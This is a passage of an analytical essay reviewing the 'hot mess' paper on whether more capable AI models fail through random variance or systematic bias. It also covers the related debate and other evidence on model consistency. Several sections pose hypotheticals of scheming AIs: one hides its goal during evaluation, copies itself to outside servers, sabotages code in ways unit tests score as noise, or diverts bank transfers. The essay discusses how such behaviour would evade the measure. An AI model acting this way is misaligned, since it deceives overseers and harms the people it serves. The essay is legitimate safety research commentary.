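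Nobody reran a task to get these figures, so they don't show whether the models fail differently on different attempts. The variance share also tends to rise automatically as a model gets closer to the reference model. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A model that gives them 90% and 10% has a variance share of about 76%. One that gives them 60% and 40% is much closer to the reference, but its share is about 99%, because the squared average disagreement shrinks faster than the variance. The effect is less simple when averaged over thousands of tokens, but it probably explains some of the increase that Chakrabarti found.

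Chakrabarti's results on false claims are easier to interpret. In long factual answers, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start to about 72% at the end, while the largest model's rose from 11% to about 28%. The largest model was still far more accurate at the end, but its rate had risen by about 17 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the smallest.

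False claims also tended to follow one another. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the version with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. One mistake may lead a larger model into a series of related errors, but the model might not make that first mistake on another attempt. Its errors would then be consistent within an answer but vary between answers, and error-incoherence measures only the variation between answers.

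### Questions with the wrong answer marked correct

Mistakes in the answer key could affect the trend on easy questions, because they make a model that reliably gives the correct answer look biased. Hägele and colleagues assume the key has no mistakes, but MMLU's certainly has some.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, including 1.42% with the wrong answer marked correct. The other faulty questions have unclear wording or options, no correct option, or more than one. Wrong answers were marked correct most often in virology (33 of 100 questions) and college chemistry (21 of 100).

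Hägele and colleagues also used 100 questions per subject, which gives small subjects with many errors, like these, more weight than they have in the full benchmark. In the experts' sample, 107 of the 5,700 questions (1.9%) had wrong labels.

That is few enough to have little effect on a weak model's accuracy, but it can account for most of a strong model's remaining errors. For example, on 100 easy questions, each with two plausible options, a small model might pick the true answer 90% of the time and a large one 99% of the time. The table gives their Brier error-incoherence when the answer key is perfect and when it marks the other plausible option as correct on two questions.

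| Answer key | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers right | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Two answers wrong | 0.78 | 0.33 |

With a perfect answer key, error-incoherence rises with model size. Two wrong labels in the key reverse the trend, because the large model makes so few real mistakes that most of its measured error comes from correct answers that the key marks wrong.

So wrong labels could explain why error-incoherence falls with size on easy questions, depending on which difficulty group they are in. Many of virology's wrong labels are on relatively simple questions, such as identifying the description of a pandemic. A large model would probably answer these quickly, which would put them in the easy group. But some chemistry questions lost an option when somebody copied them from their source, and a model might take a long time on those, which would put them in a harder group.

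Models may also have memorised some of the mistakes. In law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the official answer at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, and they suggest that the questions were in the training data. A model that repeats a mistake in the answer key is marked correct, which would weaken the effect. In virology, however, the models' answers mostly differed from the faulty official ones, and GPT-4o's score rose from 60% to 91% when the researchers counted only the sound questions.

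Questions with several correct options can have the opposite effect. If two options are equally good, a model may keep switching between them however capable it is, which counts as variance. The experts found 39 such questions in their sample. Models might well reason about these questions for a long time, and the questions would then add to the error-incoherence of the hardest group.

Removing the faulty questions and recalculating would be an easy way to check all this. The experts' annotations are public, and Aryo Gema, who led that study, also co-wrote the hot mess paper. If the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions disappeared, critics would lose some of their evidence that larger models fail more consistently. That still wouldn't confirm the hypothesis, since rising accuracy can increase error-incoherence by itself. GPQA's easy questions would need a separate check.

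### Small models trained to imitate an optimizer

Exam questions can't show whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue a goal reliably. Hägele and colleagues tried to test this with models trained only to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer's goal was to reach the lowest point of a quadratic function of four variables. The function had a condition number of 50, meaning that it curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest, so its shape is more like a long, narrow valley than a round bowl.

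The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers ran an optimizer from 20,000 random starting points around the minimum. It used steepest descent, which always moves in the direction in which the function falls fastest. Every step had a length of 0.005, and each run lasted 4,096 steps.
2. They wrote each position, and the step that the optimizer took from it, as a string of digits and signs. This produced about 80 million examples.
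3. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict the step from the position, one token at a time. The smallest had about 47,000 parameters and the largest 5 million.
4. They gave each trained model 4,096 starting points and let it take 2,048 steps from each. After every step, they added the model's prediction to its position and fed the result back in, so its mistakes could build up.
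5. They compared the final positions with the minimum. Bias measures how far the average final position was from the minimum, and variance measures how widely the final positions were spread.

Error-incoherence rose during the run in models of every size. It levelled off sooner in smaller models because they eventually lost the path and stopped making progress, which reduced their variance. Larger models stayed on the path longer. Increasing a model's size reduced its bias much more than its variance, so larger models had higher error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions coherently.

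"Variance" means something different here than in the exam experiments. Because these models always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding), all the variance comes from differences in starting point. If the researchers had treated each starting point as a separate task, as they did with each exam question, every model would have had an error-incoherence of zero. The experiment shows that models end up in different places when they start from different places, but it doesn't show that they behave unpredictably when they repeat a task.

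The optimizer that the models imitate may also contribute some variance. Its steps never get shorter, so it keeps slightly overshooting the minimum instead of settling there. Runs that arrive from different sides finish on different sides, so their final positions are scattered but average out close to the minimum. A perfect imitator would therefore show little bias and some variance. The largest models imitated the optimizer almost perfectly on the example path that the researchers plotted, so this could explain part of the trend. Measuring the optimizer's own error-incoherence would show how much.

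### The dispute over the headline result

According to the paper's abstract, the effect of size depends on the experiment, but "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". RobertM calls the emphasis on those settings selective. By his reading, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. He counts the artificial optimizer and Gemma3 on the hardest questions as exceptions, and thinks the increases in Qwen3 look like noise.

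RobertM first wrote that the models became more consistent with size in almost every experiment. He softened the claim after David Johnston, a commenter, called it false. Johnston pointed out that comparisons between frontier models show no clear trend either. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were more consistent than those of o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less consistent on others.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He found a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence in two of three settings and a mixed one in the third. But only the third setting measures real language models. The other two are the 2023 survey, which collected opinions about coherence, and the artificial optimizer.

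His overall conclusion is more cautious than the claim the abstract emphasizes. He says the relationship is complex and that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent on a fixed task. In their revised blog summary, Hägele and colleagues similarly describe an "inconsistent relationship" and say that making models larger doesn't reliably reduce error-incoherence. The Qwen3 results support this weaker claim, but not the stronger claim that failures generally become less consistent as models become more capable.

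#### Lack of ability or the wrong aim

RobertM also objects to how the paper interprets bias in the optimizer experiment. The paper introduces bias as a sign that a system is consistently pursuing the wrong goal. But a very small transformer stops short of the minimum because it can't follow the path there, not because it has a different goal, and this inability can make it fail consistently. RobertM concludes that the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems.

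RobertM had contrasted a lack of ability with a lack of propensity. Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what this distinction meant. He replied that a lack of ability could itself cause a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, and suggested that RobertM might have meant "intention". He is right about the wording, but his reply doesn't answer the objection. If much of a small model's bias comes from incompetence, a fall in bias with size may only show that larger models are more competent.

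Johnston thinks RobertM dismisses the result too quickly. He regards the experiment as some evidence that models learn the right target before they become effective general-purpose optimizers, because bias falls faster than variance, but he leaves open how strong this evidence is. He thinks the paper as a whole only very slightly supports the idea that far more capable systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming (behaving well while observed in order to pursue a hidden goal later).

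Even that may be generous to the optimizer experiment. Every training example pointed towards the same minimum, so a model had no plausible wrong goal to learn. Failures are more worrying when two goals fit the training data equally well. Johnston himself mentions an agent that learned to travel right in a video game instead of going after a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so both goals earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end. A better optimizer experiment would include two minima that coincide in training and separate in the test, and would measure which one models approach as they get larger.

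#### Can the trends predict more capable models?

Sohl-Dickstein defends extrapolating from small experiments. The total error of AI models falls smoothly with size, and these trends, known as scaling laws, often hold in much larger models. He expects similar measurements of bias and variance to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments can. RobertM rejects using trends in tiny models to draw conclusions about the inner workings of a superintelligence.

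Scaling laws are a good reason to measure bias and variance separately, but these trends are a weak basis for a forecast. In Qwen3, the direction of the trend depends on how hard the questions are, and questions that are hard for today's models may be easy for later ones. The upward trend could therefore reverse even if the underlying process stayed the same.

Sohl-Dickstein's forecast also relies on task length. Errors are less consistent on longer tasks, so he expects smarter models' errors to become less consistent as people give them more complex work. This is plausible if the work stays as hard for the new models as current work is for current ones. If models improve faster than their tasks get harder, a task that takes many steps could still be easy for them, and the experiments don't show how consistent their remaining errors would be.

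## Is consistency of errors the kind of coherence that matters for risk?

Error-incoherence measures whether a model makes the same mistake again when it repeats a task. In the usual argument, catastrophe requires a different property, which is that an AI sticks to one plan for a long time. Even a clear trend in error-incoherence would therefore matter for safety only if it were evidence of how an AI pursues goals.

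A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought the researchers had made a mistake that a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", warned about. A researcher builds something out of mathematics and software, names it after a familiar human trait, experiments on it, and then presents the results as discoveries about the trait. This is legitimate only if the researcher first shows that what they built is like the trait in every important respect.

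### Five meanings of coherence

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices and tests it by running it ten times on the same month's paperwork. The company could call the agent coherent for at least five reasons.

An AI agent that pays a household's bills might make the same errors in every attempt. If it pays the landlord twice in all ten runs, its error on that payment is all bias. If it pays the landlord twice in one run and forgets the electricity bill in another, its errors are mostly variance. The only kind of coherence that error-incoherence measures is this consistency of errors across attempts.

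An agent's errors might be consistent within a single attempt but vary between attempts. Suppose the agent misreads a supplier's currency on the first invoice and then overpays that supplier 40 times. All 40 overpayments have the same cause. But if the agent misreads the currency in only one run out of ten, each payment is right in 90% of runs, and the errors get an error-incoherence of 0.9.

Most people would call an agent coherent if it made only one mistake in a million payments, whatever pattern its mistakes followed.

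An agent's behaviour might fit one simple goal. For example, an agent that always pays the smallest invoice first follows a rule that is easy to state. A better bookkeeper would weigh discounts, late fees, the bank balance and how long suppliers will wait. This bookkeeper's behaviour is harder to summarize, but the trade-offs may be so consistent that a utility function fits every decision.

Finally, the agent's parts might work well together. They conflict if one routine pays early to collect a 1% discount while another borrows at 3% to keep the bank balance up. One commenter distinguished such conflict from a milder fault, in which the parts miss a chance to help each other. For example, the agent might store information about a discount but never use it when scheduling payments.

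A plan to seize power would depend mainly on consistency within an attempt and on parts that work together. Agreement between separate attempts matters less, because one attempt can last a long time and an agent can leave notes for later runs. It matters more if many copies of a model have to pursue the same aim without communicating.

### Relative and absolute coherence

Another commenter on RobertM's critique thought both sides were mixing up two ideas, and suggested separate names for them. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together, compared with how well they could if slightly rearranged. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all.

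A string quartet that plays almost perfectly in time has high relative coherence. A symphony orchestra whose sections keep drifting out of time has lower relative coherence but greater absolute coherence, because it coordinates a hundred players.

The commenter thinks people often lose relative coherence as they become more capable. As an infant, the commenter had perhaps five possible actions and used them well to get food and sleep. As an adult, the commenter has many projects that barely fit together and is probably missing many opportunities. The commenter accepts that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human in this sense, and a human more coherent than the first machine much smarter than people. But a young civilization of orcas would still be far safer living next to the nematode than next to humans or the machine.

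The hot mess hypothesis is plausible for relative coherence but much less plausible for absolute coherence, because solving a new problem usually requires the ability to break it into problems one can already solve and combine the solutions. One participant in the discussion granted that a developer could, in principle, improve every ability except this one. That system would be better than most people at most tasks but unable to solve anything new, whereas AI companies are trying to build systems that can solve new problems.

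An agent may also have good reason to stay somewhat disorganized. One commenter argued that reorganizing takes effort the agent could spend on its goals, so a capable agent might stop once further reorganizing was no longer worth the effort. The commenter added that an agent with open-ended goals, which always wants more of something, gains more by putting itself in order first, much as a company that plans to grow for decades has more reason to invest early.

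### Rare errors, broken models and random play

RobertM describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is about 0.999, although it rarely makes errors. RobertM sees no reason why this score should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to their interests.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in. If such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, he expected the goal to differ between copies of the model and to change over time. He made an exception for models that developers had trained directly towards a bad goal.

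The numbers don't support this conclusion. Suppose a bank's AI either sends each transfer where the customer asked or diverts it to one particular outside account, and it diverts one in every 2,000. On the Brier score, its variance is about 0.001 and its squared bias is 0.0000005, which is close to RobertM's example. If the bank makes a million transfers a day, 500 go to that account. These failures all serve the same end, and error-incoherence is high only because they are rare.

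To find out whether a model's failures serve a common goal, researchers would have to compare the failures with one another and leave out the successes. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* made a similar comparison and found that wrong answers to exam questions often clustered on one option. Clustering on a tempting wrong option doesn't reveal a goal, but the same comparison would be informative if the failures were actions such as diverting money.

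Sohl-Dickstein's claim about time has a similar weakness. He bases it on the finding that longer attempts have less consistent errors, but that finding comes from comparing separate attempts. A model that chose a different goal at the start of each long attempt and kept to it until the end could produce the same pattern.

The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Graham and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models than in the smallest, but the four alternative measures they calculated all fell from the smallest model to the largest in every model family.

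RobertM also points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent, and says the same of a rock. Sohl-Dickstein agrees about the broken model. He says the measure is undefined for the rock until someone specifies an objective and a way to compare what the rock does with the ideal.

David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, thinks this objection misses the point because the paper is about very capable systems, so the measure doesn't need to make sense for rocks. That is a fair defence of a single score for a capable model, but it works less well for a trend, since scores can rise simply because weak models stop repeating the same wrong answers.

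Another objection is that the best strategy is sometimes random. A footballer who always aims penalties to the left is easy to stop, so a good one varies the direction unpredictably. If researchers marked "left" as the correct answer, a player who chose each side half the time would have an error-incoherence of 0.5, however well he played. The commenter who raised this objection worried that the measure would count skilful behaviour as noise in many valuable and dangerous settings. The commenter also uses language models for creative writing, where too little variety is a serious fault.

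Sohl-Dickstein's answer about the rock suggests scoring outcomes instead of moves, which would partly solve the problem. For penalties, researchers would count goals. But even a perfect strategy sometimes fails because the goalkeeper guesses right, so they would also have to work out the best achievable success rate and measure error relative to it.

The objection affects what people can infer about an AI in conflict with its overseers, because such an AI would have the same reason to be unpredictable as the penalty taker. It doesn't affect the results on exams and unit tests, where answering at random doesn't help.

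### Would the measure detect a schemer?

RobertM complains that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers", which hide their real goal until they can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees. He writes that a schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it will consistently achieve a particular outcome that people don't want.

That is true only if the test includes situations in which the schemer would act on its goal. Imagine a model that answers 1,000 two-option questions, getting each one right 99% of the time. It also has a hidden goal, and copies itself to an outside computer whenever it has unsupervised access to its developer's servers. The benchmark never gives it that access, so its error-incoherence is 0.99, the same as for an honest model with the same accuracy on each question.

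Now suppose the researchers add one task that does offer the access, and the model copies itself every time. The error-incoherence on that task is 0, as Sohl-Dickstein says it should be. But the overall score falls only to 0.90, because slips on the other 1,000 questions still produce most of the error. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the model fails by accident.

Sohl-Dickstein is therefore right about how the measure would classify a schemer's failure in a situation where it always acts on its goal. RobertM worries about the time before that, when schemers "look 'incoherent' but friendly while you're measuring them". Hägele and colleagues partly accept this in their revised blog summary, acknowledging that the need for well-defined targets limits what they can confidently measure about hidden objectives.

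A schemer's failures can also count as variance when they happen during the evaluation. Suppose a coding model is trying to damage a program that has ten unit tests, and in each run it breaks one randomly chosen part, so that one test fails and which one varies between runs. Each test passes 90% of the time, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.9. If the researchers instead record only whether the program is undamaged, every run fails and the error-incoherence is 0.

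The model behaves identically in both cases, and only the scoring differs. Sabotage appears as bias only if researchers score the outcome it is meant to produce, which is difficult if they don't yet suspect what that outcome is.

### Johnston's defence

Johnston agrees that "coherence" is a questionable name for the measure but argues that the measure still bears on risk. He starts from an idea behind many predictions of AI takeover, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. On this view, an AI in situations unlike its training remains capable but stops behaving well.

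*A central AI alignment problem* calls the moment when this happens a "sharp left turn". It predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world, but that their alignment won't carry over. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* suggests that this is because neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than "acting aligned with human values". According to the essay, the main obstacle is unlikely to be AIs that are confused about what their supervisors want.

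Johnston argues that such an AI would pursue its wrong goal in the best way it could find, unless acting randomly worked at least as well. So its errors should be mostly bias.

If capabilities don't generalize further than alignment, an advanced AI in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to blunder than to pursue the wrong goal competently. Blunders might be random or depend on unimportant details, so more of the error should be variance. Johnston thinks it's fairly clear that finding mostly variance in a very powerful model would then be evidence against the takeover picture, though he doesn't know whether it would be good evidence.

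A model that picked a wrong goal at random for each attempt would fit neither description, because its errors would vary even though it was capable and misaligned. Johnston expects such a model to lose track of its goal and end up flailing.

This argument is less convincing for an agent that writes its plan in a file and rereads it, as many coding agents do. Such an agent doesn't have to remember its goal, so a randomly chosen goal could last for the whole project.

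RobertM replied that schemers are compatible with either result. Johnston answered that there are reasons to expect low variance from schemers, but no comparable reasons to expect it from systems that merely make mistakes. RobertM also wondered whether the paper should make people less worried about misaligned superintelligences that aren't schemers. Johnston thought that was the wrong lesson, because if alignment generalizes better than feared, misaligned superintelligence of any kind becomes less likely.

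The logic is sound, but the existing measurements provide little evidence to apply it to. Johnston's two pictures make different predictions about unfamiliar situations in which a model is competent enough to pursue a wrong goal. GPQA and MMLU are exams, and even a model with a hidden goal would usually try to answer exam questions correctly. Both pictures therefore predict that most errors on these exams will come from gaps in knowledge and faulty reasoning.

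Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose the observed share of variance had an 80% chance of appearing if capabilities generalize further than alignment, and a 90% chance if they don't. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should lower the probability of the first from 50% to 47%. If a better test gave a result that had a 20% chance under the first hypothesis and an 80% chance under the second, they should lower it from 50% to 20%.

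A better test would put competent models in unfamiliar situations where a wrong goal and the right one lead to different actions, and check whether the failures are consistent. Johnston thinks a well-calibrated account of the paper's results would call them "extremely weak evidence" about how more powerful systems will fail, and would express excitement at having found a way to study the question at all.

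### What the researchers conceded and what they maintain

The author who conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment also proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. In the same reply, the author listed two other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment but that the paper had not examined: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are closely related.

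According to Sohl-Dickstein, the most important changes to the blog summary were more careful language and a clearer definition. The revised summary was meant to make clear throughout that the measure is the share of error due to variance. It does not measure how total error changes with capability or how consistent a model is when it succeeds.

The researchers also softened the summary's conclusions. They changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", which is closer to what they measured. They now describe their results as "a piece of evidence" about future AI failures rather than "evidence". They also replaced a claim that the findings shift alignment research priorities with advice to worry relatively more about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward.

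They replaced a paragraph containing the warning "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI" with the one about hidden objectives, so they acknowledged a limit of the method but dropped a useful caution about how to interpret the results.

Sohl-Dickstein still defends using simple, measurable definitions to predict how superintelligent systems will behave. He has a point that a narrow measure is more useful than a broad concept nobody can test. But measuring bias and variance supports conclusions about goals only if bias corresponds to pursuing the wrong goal and variance to having no consistent goal.

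The revised summary still relies on that correspondence. Its opening lines contrast incoherence with "systematic misalignment", and it describes an error-incoherence of 0 as analogous to classic misalignment and 1 as the hot mess scenario. Readers naturally take these labels literally. Sohaib Imran, who thought it obvious that variance would make up more of the error on more complex tasks, treated bias as coherent misalignment and variance as mistakes. But a model that always misremembers the same date scores 0, and the bank's AI, which diverts one transfer in 2,000 to the same account, scores 0.9995.

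## What do other tests of consistency show as models improve?

Researchers have measured several other kinds of consistency in AI models, mostly without the hot mess hypothesis in mind. Larger models' stated preferences fit a single utility function better, and newer models can finish much longer tasks. Both findings count against the broad claim that more intelligent systems are less coherent. The evidence on errors is more mixed. AI agents that attempt the same task several times often get different results, but most of their failures would happen again on a second try.

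### Do a model's preferences fit one utility function?

Sohl-Dickstein's survey asked how well an entity's behaviour can be explained as optimizing a single fixed utility function. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested something close to this in language models by asking each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looking for a set of utilities that would explain its choices.

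They used a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool that psychologists developed for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Each outcome has an average utility and a spread around that average. It is as if the AI draws a utility for each outcome from a bell curve whenever it compares two of them, and picks the higher. If outcomes A and B have average utilities a and b and variances v and w, then:

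probability of choosing A over B = Φ((a − b) / √(v + w))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The AI should then choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. If it instead chooses C over A most of the time, its preferences are circular, like those of the traveller who kept paying for taxis, and no set of average utilities can fit them.

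The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also picked sets of three outcomes at random and calculated how likely a model's preferences were to form a circle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Random choices would form a circle a quarter of the time. In the largest models, the probability was below 1%.

This is direct evidence against the broad claim, at least for stated preferences. It is much less informative about variance, because the researchers scored the fit by whether it predicted the AI's more frequent choice. An AI that chose A over B only 60% of the time could still get a perfect score. Larger models were also more decisive. Near-ties are hard to predict, so some of the improvement in fit may come from larger models having fewer near-ties.

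The main objection, which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell make in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), is that a model's stated preferences change with how researchers ask about them. Suppose a model always ranks saving lives above saving money under one wording of a question, and always ranks them the other way under another. Tested alone, each wording would produce answers that fit a utility function perfectly, with no circular preferences, but the model would have no stable preference between lives and money.

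Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent responses across variations of the same comparison. But a model can rank outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. A test of goals would have to give the model a task and check whether its actions follow the ranking.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Another kind of consistency is whether a model that can answer a question does so every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variations.

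The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Any model that makes mistakes will show a gap of this kind. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The differences between models are more informative. Each of 12 representative models solved at least 98.5% of the families when given several tries, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. On this exam, the best models differ from the worst mainly in how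 reliably they repeat their successes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models are less consistent.

These results give more support to the narrower claim that variance will dominate the remaining errors. The five best models solved every family when allowed several tries, so a complete lack of ability explains few of their failures. However, a family score can't separate random errors from systematic ones. One model might occasionally miss any of a family's four questions, while another gets three right every time and usually fails the fourth. Both would score badly on the family, but the second model's errors are mostly systematic.

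Questions that depend on visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on these than on text questions. A model that miscounts mugs on one try in five has a lasting weakness in its vision, even though each mistake looks random.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the problem. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This was a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it selects for questions that models answer erratically, so the scores don't show how often a model gets easy questions wrong in general.

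### AI agents that repeat a task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran a similar test on agents, using two benchmarks and 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, running code or reading files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer who wants, for example, to change a booking. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench tasks whose answers an earlier study had checked. Each agent attempted every task five times.

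Their measure of outcome consistency depends on p, the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. The finding is some of the best support outside the hot mess paper for the broad claim, and the explanation resembles Sohl-Dickstein's argument that intelligent systems are harder to constrain because they can do more things.

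But an agent can also get a high consistency score by failing consistently. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate succeeded 80% of the time and scored 0.85. The lowest consistency score, 0.55, went to an agent that succeeded about half the time. A small model may therefore look consistent because it can't do many of the tasks.

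Error-incoherence is more useful here because it considers only the failures. It can be worked out from the published scores. If each task counts as a single test that an agent passes or fails, the variance is p(1 − p), and (2p − 1)² is the same as 1 − 4p(1 − p). So:

error-incoherence = (1 − outcome consistency) / (4 × (1 − accuracy))

Variance calculated from five attempts is a fifth too small on average, so it needs to be multiplied by 5/4. The table divides the 15 agents into three groups of five by accuracy.

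| Agents | Average accuracy | Average outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five least accurate | 33% | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Middle five | 56% | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Five most accurate | 77% | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Outcome consistency dips and then rises, as we would expect if agents go from failing most tasks, to solving them sometimes, to solving most of them. Error-incoherence roughly doubles between the weakest group and the middle one, then hardly changes. The increase somewhat supports the claim about errors, although rising accuracy alone could produce it.

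Even in the most accurate group, if we pick a failure at random and run the task again, the agent will succeed only about a quarter of the time, so most of these agents' failures are repeated. In Lee's data on tool use, where the tasks were harder for the models involved, the figure was even lower, at about a tenth.

The temperature settings may have affected the results. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which removes most of the randomness in a model's choice of words. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran at the companies' defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so the difference in settings could make newer models look less consistent than older ones. For the models that ran at zero, the setting could also make error-incoherence lower than it would be in ordinary use.

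GAIA has three levels of difficulty, so it also offers a check on the finding that errors become less consistent on harder tasks. On the harder levels, outcomes were more consistent for some agents and less consistent for others. The researchers think the increases probably come from agents that fail hard tasks every time. Outcome consistency counts successes as well as errors, so these results neither confirm nor contradict Hägele and colleagues' finding.

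Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The change in order has little bearing on the hypothesis, because an agent can pursue the same goal by taking the same steps in a different order.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose a lot. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Overall reliability combines consistency with other qualities, such as how well an agent handles software faults and how accurately it judges its own chance of success. Slow progress on this combined score isn't evidence that coherence is falling, but it fits the weak version of the hypothesis, in which coherence doesn't reliably rise with intelligence.

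#### Changing the wording of a task

One of those other qualities is whether an agent still performs well when a request is rephrased. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. On τ-bench, most of the leading models did almost as well as with the original wording, but on GAIA the accuracy of several fell sharply. A slight misreading may do no harm to an airline agent, which has only a few possible actions, but it may lead an agent searching the web to look for the wrong thing and not recover.

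Romanou and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, similarly reworded questions from widely used benchmarks without changing their meaning. They separated the variation in performance due to wording from that due to question difficulty. Wording affected performance in models of different sizes and with different reasoning settings, sometimes enough to change which model ranked higher. Larger models still have this fault, which gives some support to the weak version of the hypothesis but doesn't show that the fault gets worse as models improve.

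Sensitivity to wording also makes error-incoherence depend on how researchers set up a test. If a model always answers a question correctly in one wording and always gives the same wrong answer in another, researchers who use only the second wording will record an error-incoherence of 0. If they switch between the two wordings at random, they will record 0.5 on the Brier measure. Hägele and colleagues varied the example questions shown before each multiple-choice question but kept the question the same, so they would count errors caused by an unlucky wording as bias. Some errors that look systematic in their results may therefore fit the hot mess picture.

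### Longer tasks and more reliable steps

The best-known evidence on whether AI can pursue one goal for a long time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. It defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length.

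Time horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), the update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months (130.8 days) for models released since 2023.

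The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could more than double a model's horizon or more than halve it, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal proportional increases in the horizon aren't equally hard for AI to achieve. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

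None of this puts the direction of the trend in doubt, and the trend counts strongly against the broad claim, because an agent that became less and less able to stick to a goal could not complete longer and longer projects. But agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon of 40 hours doesn't mean that an agent works for 40 hours. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. The trend is evidence that models can stick to a goal they are given, but it doesn't show whether they have lasting goals of their own.

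#### How many steps can an agent take?

Small improvements in reliability can make a large difference to the length of task an agent can finish. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is pⁿ. It falls to 50% when:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

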